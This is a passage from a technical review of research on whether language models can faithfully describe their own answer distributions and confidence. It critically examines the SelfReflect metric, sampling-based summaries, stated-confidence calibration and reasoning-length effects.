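2. Sample another 50 answers at temperature 1 and hide their words one at a time, skipping stop words such as "the" and "of".
3. Ask the judge for the missing word twice, once with the question and the report in its context and once with the question and the first 50 answers.
4. Flatten both sets of predicted probabilities with a temperature of 5, so that synonyms get some weight.
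5. Take the 1-Wasserstein distance between them.

The score is the average distance over all hidden words, all 50 held-out answers and 1,000 questions per dataset. Lower is better.

Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate this comparison with the Australian question. The report gives 70% to Edmund Barton and also mentions Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin", whose first name the illustration changes. The held-out answer is "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." The judge gives the leading candidates for the blank probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.01 when the report is in its context, and 0.78, 0.18 and 0.01 when the samples are.

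The main text doesn't specify a ground distance, but the appendix states that the Wasserstein distance reduces to half the sum of absolute differences, which is again total variation, now over the judge's vocabulary. The three listed words contribute ½(0.08 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.09. The leftover probability is 0.01 in one distribution and 0.03 in the other, which brings the distance to about 0.10. Moving probability from "Barton" to "Deakin" adds as much distance as moving it to "banana", and a synonym counts as a different word unless the judge gives it some probability.

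These figures seem to be the judge's probabilities before flattening. A temperature of 5 raises each probability to the power 1/5 before normalising, so Deakin's 0.28 becomes 0.78 and his 0.18 becomes 0.71, and a ten-point disagreement nearly disappears. If the report had not mentioned him and the judge had given him 0.0001, that would become 0.16. Leaving out a candidate should therefore worsen the score much more than giving the wrong percentage for one.

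In an example from the appendix, the question is who received the first Nobel Prize in physics. Of the seven sampled answers, four name Wilhelm Röntgen, two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman together, and one names Henri Becquerel. For simplicity, the same seven answers serve as both context and test.

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen | 0.102 |
| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman, or Röntgen | 0.092 |
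| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman, or Becquerel | 0.084 |
| The same, with Röntgen's discovery of X-rays added | 0.078 |

A report that lists all the candidates but puts the wrong one first scores better than a report that names only the most frequent one. This ranking might suit a user who wants to know which answers to check, but not one who wants the model's best answer.

### Testing the metric on summaries of known quality

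Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether better summaries get better scores. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write pairs of summaries from sampled answers, deliberately making one better than the other. Bad summaries change key facts. Almost-good summaries contain nothing false but leave out possibilities or details. The other pairs test narrower differences. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method preferred the better summary, averaged over three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA).

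| Better summary | Worse summary | SelfReflect | LM judge | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | bad | 98.8 | 98.3 | 80.2 |
| good | almost good | 93.2 | 47.3 | 60.8 |
| detailed | details removed | 93.1 | 59.9 | 39.7 |
| candidates ranked in words | most frequent answer only | 85.3 | 19.4 | 48.7 |
| candidates ranked in words | candidates joined by "or" | 72.8 | 34.6 | 52.9 |
| candidates with percentages | candidates joined by "or" | 80.1 | 35.1 | 69.1 |

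The LM judge is a language model that reads the samples and the summary, reasons about them and gives a score from 0 to 10. It detects false facts but not omissions. Some of its failures may be ties, which are likely on such a coarse scale. The 2025 paper describes the judge as the same model that fills in the words for SelfReflect, so a larger model might well do better at direct rating.

Optimal transport is closest to the multiple-choice method. A language model splits the summary into mutually exclusive statements with probabilities, and a second model estimates how strongly each statement entails each sample and vice versa. The ground distance is found by subtracting each of the two estimates from one and multiplying the results. This may explain the poor result on details. "Röntgen, for his discovery of X-rays" entails "Röntgen", so one factor is near zero and omitting the X-rays adds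 almost nothing to the distance.

SelfReflect does worst on pairs that differ only in how they present the relative probabilities, as expected from the flattening. Its results also vary by dataset. It rated the ranked candidates better than the most frequent answer alone in 95% of pairs from Natural Questions but in only 69% from TriviaQA, with a margin of 13 points. The 2025 paper used only Natural Questions and so reported slightly higher figures, 99.8% for good against bad and 94.2% for good against almost good. Human-written summaries for 334 other questions gave nearly the same results, 99.7% and 94.6%.

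Kirchhof and colleagues also tried four judge models and concluded that the choice of judge makes little difference. This holds for the first two rows of the table, where every judge scored at least 93%. But when Microsoft's Phi-4 judged summaries of its own answers, it preferred ranked candidates to the most frequent answer in only 48% of pairs, no better than chance. A judge with half a billion parameters could not tell good summaries from bad ones.

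### Agreement with exact distances and with people

Multiple-choice questions allow a direct check, because the true distance between a summary and the sampled answers can be calculated. Kirchhof and colleagues sampled answers from each of two models to 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They wrote summaries of varying quality, including faithful percentages, overconfident ones and random ones. For each question, they ranked the summaries by SelfReflect and by the Wasserstein distance between stated and sampled percentages. The average rank correlation with Wasserstein distance was 0.65 for SelfReflect and 0.76 for the LM judge. The judge's advantage came from Gemma 3 12B, where its correlation was 0.80 and SelfReflect's was 0.66. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both were 0.56.

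When Kirchhof and colleagues averaged scores over the whole dataset before ranking the types of summary, SelfReflect and the LM judge both had a correlation of 1.00. They argue that this is the result that matters, because they designed SelfReflect to compare methods over thousands of questions. But a perfect correlation is not hard to reach with only a few types of summary to rank. If a report states percentages for a fixed set of options, there is little reason to use either judge-based method instead of calculating the distance directly.

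The last test compared the metric with human readers. For 200 TriviaQA questions, five raters per comparison saw ten answers from Phi-4 and two summaries, and chose the summary that better represented the answers. Krippendorff's α measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.690 between SelfReflect and the majority of raters, close to the 0.723 between individual raters. The LM judge reached 0.517.

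Easy comparisons with bad summaries raise these averages. When raters chose between a good summary and the greedy answer, SelfReflect's agreement with them was 0.489, compared with 0.441 between raters and −0.063 for the LM judge. The comparison most relevant to single-generation reports is between the greedy answer and a summary that Phi-4 wrote after reasoning about the possible answers, without seeing any samples. Here SelfReflect's agreement was 0.329, below the 0.452 between raters and the 0.490 for a simple comparison of text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). The confidence intervals overlap, so embeddings may not be better, but the evidence from human readers is weakest for the kind of comparison that the metric is later used to make.

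### Weaknesses and the replies to them

A SelfReflect score means little by itself. In the Nobel example, the best summary scored 0.078 and the bare greedy answer 0.102, so the useful range is narrow and its lower end is well above zero. Even a report of the exact answer probabilities would probably not reach zero, because the fifty samples in the other context differ from those probabilities by chance and the judge handles lists and sentences differently. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that scores need baselines and use the greedy answer as one. They also considered counting how often the two contexts lead to the same top word, which would give a percentage that is easier to interpret, but rejected this measure because it was less sensitive to the difference between good and almost-good summaries.

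The metric is also noisy. They estimate that it ranks a pair wrongly on around 5% of questions, mostly when the two scores are nearly equal. They recommend averaging over 1,000 questions, which takes 67 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. A rougher version with 500 questions, and 10 answers instead of 50, takes nine minutes. Putting only one sampled answer in the context is not valid, because the best possible report would then be a copy of that answer.

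A report that listed all fifty samples would probably score very well but be tedious to read. Kirchhof and colleagues reply that brevity is a separate quality and ask researchers to publish the length of summaries alongside the score. Extra length also stops improving the score at some point. As the number of its own answers that a model summarised rose from 40 to 100, the summaries grew longer but the score stayed at 0.082.

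The score also depends on wording. The hidden words include names, verbs and incidental details, so a report that uses the same phrases as the samples makes the hidden words easier to predict. Flattening is meant to reduce this effect, and Kirchhof and colleagues regard details as part of what a faithful summary should convey. But they told Gemini to write its summaries in the wording of the original answers, so the tests with those summaries don't show how much worse a faithful report would score if it used different words. The greedy answer is usually phrased like a sample, which could give it an advantage over a report that lists percentages in an unusual format.

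Finally, the rest of a sentence can give away the missing word. A judge may complete "It was Henri _ who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics" with "Becquerel" from general knowledge. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that such knowledge affects both predictions equally and so cancels out. This cancellation keeps the comparison unbiased, but if the judge guesses "Becquerel" in both contexts, the score won't show that the report left him out.

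## One-generation reports compared with reports written from samples

Kirchhof and colleagues used the SelfReflect metric to test whether models can describe their own answer distributions in one generation. They tested twenty open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, including sixteen instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families and four trained to reason. They conclude that modern models are "across the board, incapable of revealing what they are uncertain about" unless someone first samples answers from them. The scores support most of this conclusion, but the benchmark tests a narrower ability than the wording suggests.

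### The four conditions and their scores

Each model responded to 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA under four conditions:

- Greedy: the model gives its greedy answer and mentions no alternatives.
- Direct prompt: the model summarises "all possible answers", using phrases such as "most likely" and "could also be" where some are likelier than others. If there is only one clear answer, it should give just that.
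- Chain of thought: the instructions are the same, but the model first reasons about which answers are possible and how likely they are.
- Sample-and-summarise: the model sees ten or twenty of its own independent answers and summarises them.

The first three conditions need only one generation. The table gives scores for some of the models in thousandths, so 91 means 0.091. Lower scores are better. The second column is the share of questions on which the model always gave the same answer. The reasoning models had only one condition in which they reported from a single generation, and the table lists it under chain of thought.

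| Model | One answer only | Greedy | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | – | 96 | – | 105 | 91 | 90 |
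| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | – | 93 | – | 96 | 86 | 85 |

Reports written after reasoning were less faithful than the greedy answer in thirteen of the sixteen instruction-tuned models and in all four reasoning models. The three exceptions, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Ministral 8B, improved by about 2 points each. The direct prompt lowered faithfulness less than chain of thought did in eleven of the sixteen models. The trace mostly moved the report further from the samples, although it should have helped the model survey its alternatives.

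With twenty samples in context, fifteen of the sixteen models scored 4 to 8 points higher than their greedy answers. The score of the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did not change. Most of the benefit came from the first ten samples. On a separate set of questions, summaries that people wrote from Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers scored 90 and the model's own summaries scored 88, so better summarising may add little. Having the models critique and revise their summaries with ten more samples changed most scores by a point or less.

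Sampling takes longer than generating one answer, but the time grows more slowly than the number of samples. Averaged over the sixteen models, a greedy answer took 1.56 seconds of GPU time, chain of thought 2.48, ten samples with a summary 3.65, and twenty samples 4.50. Twenty samples took only about three times as long as one greedy answer, presumably because a GPU can process many short answers together. For Llama 3.1 70B, chain of thought took as long as ten samples, about 10.6 seconds. Summaries from ten samples averaged 175 characters, those from chain of thought 303, and greedy answers 105.

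### Why the greedy answer is a strong baseline

If all fifty samples name Barton, "It was Edmund Barton" is the best possible summary, and greedy decoding produces it without extra computation. Qwen2.5 72B always gave the same answer on half of the questions. On that half, adding another answer, such as Deakin, can only lower the report's score. Even if its reports beat the greedy answer by 6 points on every question in the other half, a 6-point loss on this half would cancel the gain. Gemma 3 27B always gave the same answer on 93% of TriviaQA questions, and even reports written from twenty samples did not improve on its greedy score of 91 on that dataset.

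Hedging on settled questions does not explain the whole failure. Qwen2.5 72B gave only one answer to 85% of the questions in TriviaQA, 48% in Natural Questions and 18% in SimpleQA. Since its answers usually varied on SimpleQA, chain of thought should at least match the greedy answer there if hedging were the only problem. Instead it scored 100, which is worse than the 87 for twenty samples and even the 95 for the greedy answer, which reports no uncertainty.

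Chain of thought scored better than greedy decoding, by 1 to 5 points, for the five models that gave the same answer every time on 5% or less of the SimpleQA questions. It scored worse for the other eleven, which did so on at least 15%. Qwen2.5 1.5B gained the most, improving from 98 to 93, although twenty samples brought it to 89. The five models don't need to recognise which questions are open, because nearly all the questions are, and a rough list of candidates may well be closer to their samples than a single name.

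### What the reports list instead

To find out what goes wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues looked at the chain-of-thought summaries from Qwen2.5 72B. For 500 questions from each dataset, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify both the samples and the summary as certain (one answer) or uncertain (several conflicting answers).

| | Summary certain | Summary uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Samples certain | 18% | 36% |
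| Samples uncertain | 7% | 39% |

They describe the two classifications as nearly independent. This is close to the truth but slightly too strong. The samples were certain on 54% of questions, and the summary hedged on 36/54, or 67%, of those. On the other 46%, it hedged on 39/46, or 85%. The phi coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match:

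φ = (0.18 × 0.39 − 0.36 × 0.07) / √(0.54 × 0.46 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.21.

Across 1,500 questions, a correlation of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the model could produce it just by hedging more on the harder datasets, without distinguishing between questions within a dataset. Repeating the calculation for each dataset, using the rounded percentages, gives the following results.

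| Questions | Hedged when samples agree | Hedged when samples conflict | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 85% | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 58% | 81% | 0.18 |
| Natural Questions | 71% | 80% | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 91% | 88% | −0.03 |

The summaries give a clear but weak indication of which TriviaQA questions the model would answer inconsistently. This link is barely distinguishable from chance on Natural Questions and disappears on SimpleQA. Some of the apparent overhedging may also come from the classification rules. Gemini could call a set of samples certain even if one or two answers differed from the rest, but a summary that mentioned a single unlikely alternative counted as uncertain, even though it might have been faithful.

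The published examples suggest that real overhedging is common too. Asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, the model answered 1988 in all ten samples shown. Its summary gave 1988 as the most likely year but added that the exhibition could have been as early as 1986. For a question about which University of Puerto Rico campus a politician had taught at, all ten samples named Río Piedras, and the summary added Mayagüez and Cayey.

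The model can also express uncertainty about a question on which its answers do vary, but list the wrong alternatives. Ten samples gave ten different dates for the founding of Valdivia, a municipality in Colombia. The model's summary listed two dates in 1679, but neither those dates nor that year appeared in the samples. In another case, seven samples gave the A65 as the road through Preston and Harrogate and three gave the A59, but the model wrote in its summary that no single A-road passes through both. These lists seem to reflect what someone might reasonably guess, such as other campuses of the same university, even if the model itself never gives those answers.

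Such guesses are sometimes right. Kirchhof and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer to Natural Questions items appeared in each type of output from the same model. They also had a language model judge whether each output included the correct answer.

| Output | Average overlap with the correct answer | Judge found the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.5% | 71.3% |
| Direct prompt | 62.0% | 72.2% |
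| Chain of thought | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| Sample-and-summarise | 65.6% | 76.0% |

Chain-of-thought summaries cover the truth more often than greedy answers do, even though they are less faithful to the samples. This is partly because an extra candidate can raise a summary's score on both measures of coverage, while a wrong one does not lower it. If the model always answers 1988, adding 1986 gives it a second chance to be right but misrepresents its answer distribution. The choice of candidates also seems to matter, because sample-and-summarise summaries covered the correct answer more often than chain-of-thought summaries did, and those written from ten samples were shorter.

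### How far the negative result reaches

The main limitation is that Kirchhof and colleagues drew all the reference samples without reasoning, even for the reasoning models, which reasoned only when they wrote their reports. A report could therefore perfectly describe the answers a model gives after reasoning and still score badly, because it was compared with answers given without reasoning. The benchmark has no condition in which both the answers and the report follow a reasoning trace, which is the case where differences between traces matter most.

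For two of the four reasoning models, the samples came from a different model. Kirchhof and colleagues could switch off reasoning in Qwen3 but found no way to do so in QwQ 32B or in DeepSeek's R1 version of Qwen2.5 32B. For those two, they used samples and greedy answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, because both models derive from it. The two models' reports were 9 and 12 points worse than the greedy answers. The two Qwen3 models had to match their own samples, and their reports were only 3 points and 1 point worse. The four results are therefore much weaker evidence that reasoning models fail than they first appear, although neither Qwen3 model beat its greedy answer. Qwen2.5 32B scored 105 with chain of thought, the same as QwQ, so it gained no visible advantage from describing its own answers.

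The wording of the prompts may also be a problem. Both single-generation prompts ask for the possible answers to the question, and neither mentions what the model would say if asked repeatedly, so a model that lists reasonable guesses has arguably followed the instructions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes a more direct prompt for questions about behaviour, which asks in how many of 100 similar situations the model would take a given action. An optional addition asks for how it would actually act. A factual version could ask how many of 100 fresh runs would name Barton. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has models reason step by step and assign probabilities to up to four answers and "None of the above". But its prompt asks for confidence, and its evaluation checks predictions against reference answers, so it tests agreement with the truth.

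Because the score depends partly on wording, sample-and-summarise can gain an advantage by copying phrases from the samples, which a model writing a single-generation report has not seen. The Gemma models' greedy answers averaged 23 to 38 characters, and their chain-of-thought summaries were four to eight times as long. These models also had the largest losses, of 13 to 20 points, some of which may come from the difference in form. But style can't explain the whole benefit of sampling. For Qwen2.5 72B, twenty samples improved the score by about 9 points on SimpleQA and 4 on TriviaQA, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from reporting real alternatives.

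The differences in the table are small partly because they average over many settled questions, where a perfect report would gain little or nothing. Even a clear correction changes the score only slightly. In the Nobel Prize example, putting the most frequent candidate first instead of a rarer one improved it by 8 points. The more serious problem is that the benchmark covers only short factual questions. Kirchhof and colleagues also repeated the test on nine models with HotpotQA, giving them a relevant Wikipedia page with each question. The models were more often certain, and the differences shrank. Qwen2.5 72B scored 78 with greedy decoding, 80 with chain of thought and 76 with twenty samples. Three of the nine models did about a point better with chain of thought than with greedy decoding, and all nine did better with samples.

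### Letting a model act on its own samples

No one seems to have repeated the benchmark directly on models released in 2026. The closest test from that year is *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), which gave models ten of their own answers and asked them to choose between answering directly, asking the user to clarify, and abstaining. This choice is a very coarse report of the answer distribution, because a model should answer when its samples agree and ask for clarification or abstain when they conflict. In the comparison condition, models had the same three options but saw no samples.

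Baan and colleagues tested three OLMo models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real Google searches of which more than half are ambiguous. For each question, they measured the semantic entropy of each model's ten answers. With samples in context, Qwen3 14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered directly when entropy was low, and clarified or abstained more often as it rose. Without samples, their choices did not follow entropy. Qwen3 8B and OLMo3 showed similar patterns, but the two OLMo2 models did not, perhaps because they follow instructions less well.

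This extends the result to a closed model and a different task. It does not test long reasoning traces, because Baan and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode to save tokens. It also shows that a model can partly identify difficult questions without tracking its own samples. When Gemini decided without samples whether to answer or abstain, its ordinary answers were correct on 63.1% of the questions it chose to answer and 27.3% of those it chose to abstain on. With samples, the gap was wider, at 67.3% and 19.5%. For Qwen3 14B, the figures were 45.2% and 19.6% without samples, and 68.5% and 12.2% with them.

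A model can misinterpret samples of its own answers. When its answers named different actors for the same role, a model sometimes invented other adaptations of the film to explain the conflict, then asked the user which one they meant. It treated a gap in its knowledge as an ambiguity in the question. In a plain summary of fifty sampled answers to a question about the highest award in the Boys' Brigade, Qwen2.5 72B listed eleven awards. The list may be faithful to the samples, but a user could reasonably prefer to hear that the model doesn't know.

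Sampling can be relatively efficient compared with reasoning. In preliminary tests, Baan and colleagues found that thinking mode in Qwen3 used seven times as many output tokens as a direct answer and raised accuracy by only 2 points. Ten samples use ten times as many tokens as a direct answer, plus a further prompt, but they can run in parallel. Asking for short answers cut their length by up to a factor of ten without much loss of accuracy, but it often removed remarks about how the model had interpreted the question, which help it tell ambiguity from ignorance.

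### Stated probabilities and sampling frequencies

A single hedge or percentage is a simpler report than a list of candidates, but models do poorly at this too. Yona and colleagues describe a version of the faithfulness score for hedged wording that gives equal weight to each level of sample confidence, so that a model can't do well just by being confident about easy questions. They report that current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. A model that never hedged would score about 0.5, because its faithfulness on each claim would equal its sample confidence, which averages 0.5 when levels from 0 to 1 are weighted equally. Some leading models therefore do somewhat better than a model that never hedges, and others do no better.

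*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, before any extra training, the stated confidence of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.535, close to guessing. When the model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, it got all ten right on 48.2% of them and none right on 36.5%. On another set of questions, the number of correct samples predicted whether an answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.999, though this is not a fair target for a report because counting correct samples requires the answer key. The sample results show that the model's chance of success was close to 0 or 1 on most questions, but its stated confidence reflected almost none of this.

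*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer is correct. This agreement with later behaviour is not evidence of faithfulness in the sense used here, because a model could stand by an answer that it would give in only three runs out of ten.

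In forecasting, the mismatch can be useful. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared the probability a model states for an event with its share of "yes" answers when asked ten times whether the event will happen. The share of "yes" answers gave less accurate forecasts and had mixed effects on calibration, so the two numbers must differ, and a forecaster would do better to use the stated probability. A model that assigns a 70% probability to an event can sensibly answer "yes" every time, but 70% would then be a poor description of its answers.

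The same gap is clearer in tasks that prescribe a distribution. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B was good at judging which coin bias had produced a set of 100 flips but could not reliably generate flips with a requested bias. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that when the target was a uniform choice, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. If there were four options, a model that described its choices as uniform would match its instructions, but its description would be at a total variation distance of at least 0.69 from its own samples. Training can also reverse the pattern. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, ranked second when its samples had to match human data but last when it had to state the distribution.

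### A possible counterexample

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a more positive result. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and estimated the distribution after reasoning by averaging the probabilities of the actions over ten reasoning runs. They also asked each model, without letting it reason, either to predict its eventual choice or to solve the dilemma immediately. GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate answers to the distribution after reasoning, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Naphade and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour.

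The result is interesting because the reference comes from reasoning runs, which the SelfReflect benchmark lacks. But the evidence is weaker than they claim. Their measure penalises overconfidence heavily, so the prediction could win by being more cautious. Suppose the distribution after reasoning is 70 to 30. An immediate answer with probabilities of 99 and 1% has a divergence of

0.7 ln(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.01) ≈ 0.78 nats,

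while an uninformative prediction of 50–50 has a divergence of only 0.08. A comparison with a constant 50–50 prediction would help to rule this out. The predictions were also averages over ten runs, so they do not show what one report can do. And since the reference averages probabilities instead of counting decisions, it may partly reflect what the model says about its choice at the end of each run. Counting the choices in fresh runs would avoid that problem.

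*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether a model could use a reasoning trace to predict its own behaviour more deliberately. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 70B had to find the smallest change to a description of a house that would change its own judgement of the price. A six-step plan told it to consider candidate changes, predict its response to each one and revise accordingly. The model made these predictions in its trace, but many were wrong. The share of proposed changes that altered its judgement rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the changes exceeded the minimum needed by a wider margin. The paper suggests a plausible reason, which is that standard training rewards knowledge of the world and success at tasks but never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate context.

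## Whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence informative

In the SelfReflect benchmark, most models' reports were less faithful to their own samples when the models reasoned first. Reasoning can still improve a simpler report, the percentage confidence a model gives for its answer, if that report is judged by whether right answers get higher percentages than wrong ones. Podolak and Verma measured this improvement by controlling how long a model reasoned. They concluded that the model has no stored uncertainty to read and has to write out alternatives to estimate its confidence. The improvement looks real, but it doesn't establish that conclusion.

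### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. Of their 270 questions, 125 were school and competition mathematics problems. The other 145 came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU and mostly tested factual knowledge. Podolak and Verma removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so the model had to produce every answer itself.

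They controlled the length of the trace with budget forcing. If the model tried to stop reasoning before it had used its token budget, the program appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, the program cut off the trace, and the model had to state an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. In a published example, the model places the Fitzwilliam Museum in Cambridge, considers and rejects Oxford, and is double-checking when the program cuts it off mid-sentence. It then answers Cambridge with 95% confidence.

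Without a trace, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it reached 0.80. Average confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%. Although 80% is still far too high for wrong answers, AUROC could rise because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so the longer traces changed which answers were wrong as well as how confident the model was in them. The factual questions largely avoid this complication, because at about 220 tokens accuracy had hardly changed, from 51% to 53%, while the AUROC had risen from 0.66 to 0.84. Reasoning seems to have made the model's confidence in these answers more informative without making the answers much more accurate.

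Longer reasoning may not always make stated confidence more informative. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that it can inflate confidence, but they tested only 47 trick questions, mainly on one 8-billion-parameter model. They also report a calibration error of 0.015 at the longest setting and a gap between average confidence and accuracy above 0.25 at every setting. Calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

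### One trace or ten short answers

Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which they computed from ten answers given without reasoning at temperature 1. The ten short answers together used about as many tokens as one 220-token reasoning trace, so the two methods required roughly the same compute.

| Questions | Method | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
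| Facts | confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts | semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | confidence after reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |
| All | confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | confidence after reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
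| All | semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |

On factual questions, the confidence intervals for semantic entropy and stated confidence overlap. Semantic entropy performed clearly better on mathematics, and stated confidence came close to it only after about 3,500 tokens.

However, the two methods scored different sets of answers. Semantic entropy had to identify errors among answers given without reasoning, and in mathematics only a quarter of those answers were right. A model that attempts a competition problem without reasoning may well produce ten different wrong numbers, and the resulting high entropy makes the failure obvious. The errors that remain after reasoning could be harder to detect. The table therefore doesn't show which method would find more errors on the same answers.

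After reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 on the full set of questions, lower than on either subject alone. The full set adds pairs in which one answer is factual and the other mathematical, and confidence must have ranked these mixed pairs worse than pairs from the same subject. An answer given 90% confidence in one subject was apparently less likely to be right than an answer given 90% in the other. Semantic entropy's AUROC did not drop in this way, since its 0.88 on the full set lies between its scores on the two subjects.

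### A second model that reads the trace

If the model's confidence comes from the alternatives it writes down, another model should be able to recover that confidence by reading them. Podolak and Verma tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the reader model:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads a full trace of about 3,400 tokens and lists the candidate answers.
2. The experimenters give each candidate a letter and add an option for "none" or "unknown".
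3. GPT-4o-mini reads the trace and predicts, with a single letter, which answer the writer will give.
4. The experimenters take the probabilities of the letters and compute their entropy, which is high when the reader is unsure.

With the full traces, DeepSeek's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.851, and the reader's entropy had an AUROC of 0.841. Their rank correlation was 0.57 in absolute value. Both the correlation and the reader's AUROC were lower when the reader saw less of the trace. Podolak and Verma infer that almost all of the confidence signal is in the text.

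Two scores can have the same AUROC and still rely on different information. The correlation of 0.57 between the reader's ranking and the model's means that one accounts for only about a third of the variance in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Some of the rest may be noise, because models tend to state a few round percentages, but some could be information available to the model and missing from the trace. One could test this by taking questions to which the reader assigned the same confidence and checking whether the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

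*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar test, which measures how much AUROC improves when stated confidence is added to a score computed from the model's reasoning. The gain was 0.112 for a Claude model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 0.006 for Claude on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Gemini on medical questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself but added only 0.002. So stated confidence sometimes contains information that the score lacks, but this information could still come from the reasoning text, since the score may not capture everything in it.

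The reader, GPT-4o-mini, may also draw on what it learned in training. If a trace placed the Fitzwilliam Museum in Oxford, the reader might keep some probability on Cambridge, even though its instructions forbid it to give its own answer. Its entropy would then rise on the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. The prompt for the first step makes this more likely because it requires the list to include the correct answer even if that answer never appears in the trace. The reader's own knowledge could explain part of the result, but not all of it, because its AUROC improved as it was given more of the trace.

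A more basic problem is that both accounts of confidence predict this result. The system prompt told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and in the museum example it writes "My confidence is high". If remarks like this came from a stored belief, the reader could pick up the belief from them. If they came from comparing Cambridge with Oxford in the trace, the reader could make the same comparison. The reader's success shows that the information was in the trace by the end, but not how it got there.

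### Whether a bad number means no stored uncertainty

Podolak and Verma also point to the near-chance AUROC without reasoning, arguing that a model with access to its own uncertainty should have been able to state it immediately. But the AUROC without reasoning was 0.66 on factual questions, which suggests that the model had some information before it wrote a trace. A model may also have information about its uncertainty without being able to express it as a percentage.

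*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compares two confidence scores for the same multiple-choice answers, which four models gave without reasoning. The probability of the chosen option's letter, after a calibration step, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, depending on the model and benchmark. The models' own confidence ratings, on a ten-level scale, had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65. So a single pass through the network produced information about correctness that was mostly missing from the ratings. This shows at least that uninformative ratings aren't evidence that the network lacks this information, although multiple-choice questions are an easy case because the network computes the probability of every option at once.

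Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found that how often a model is wrongly certain depends heavily on how it reports its confidence. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories with reasoning switched off. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not the white one, so it may or may not be in the blue one. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence with a word like "is" or "might", in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

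They then looked for internal features, or patterns of activation, that promote words such as "might". Amplifying the twenty strongest corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentences and 30 of 82 in the version with "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 in the ratings. The model had an internal representation of uncertainty that could change its words but hardly affected its numbers. The experiment used one small model, and the uncertainty concerned what a story left open rather than how the model's own answers vary. Still, an observer who saw only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the model had no representation of uncertainty.

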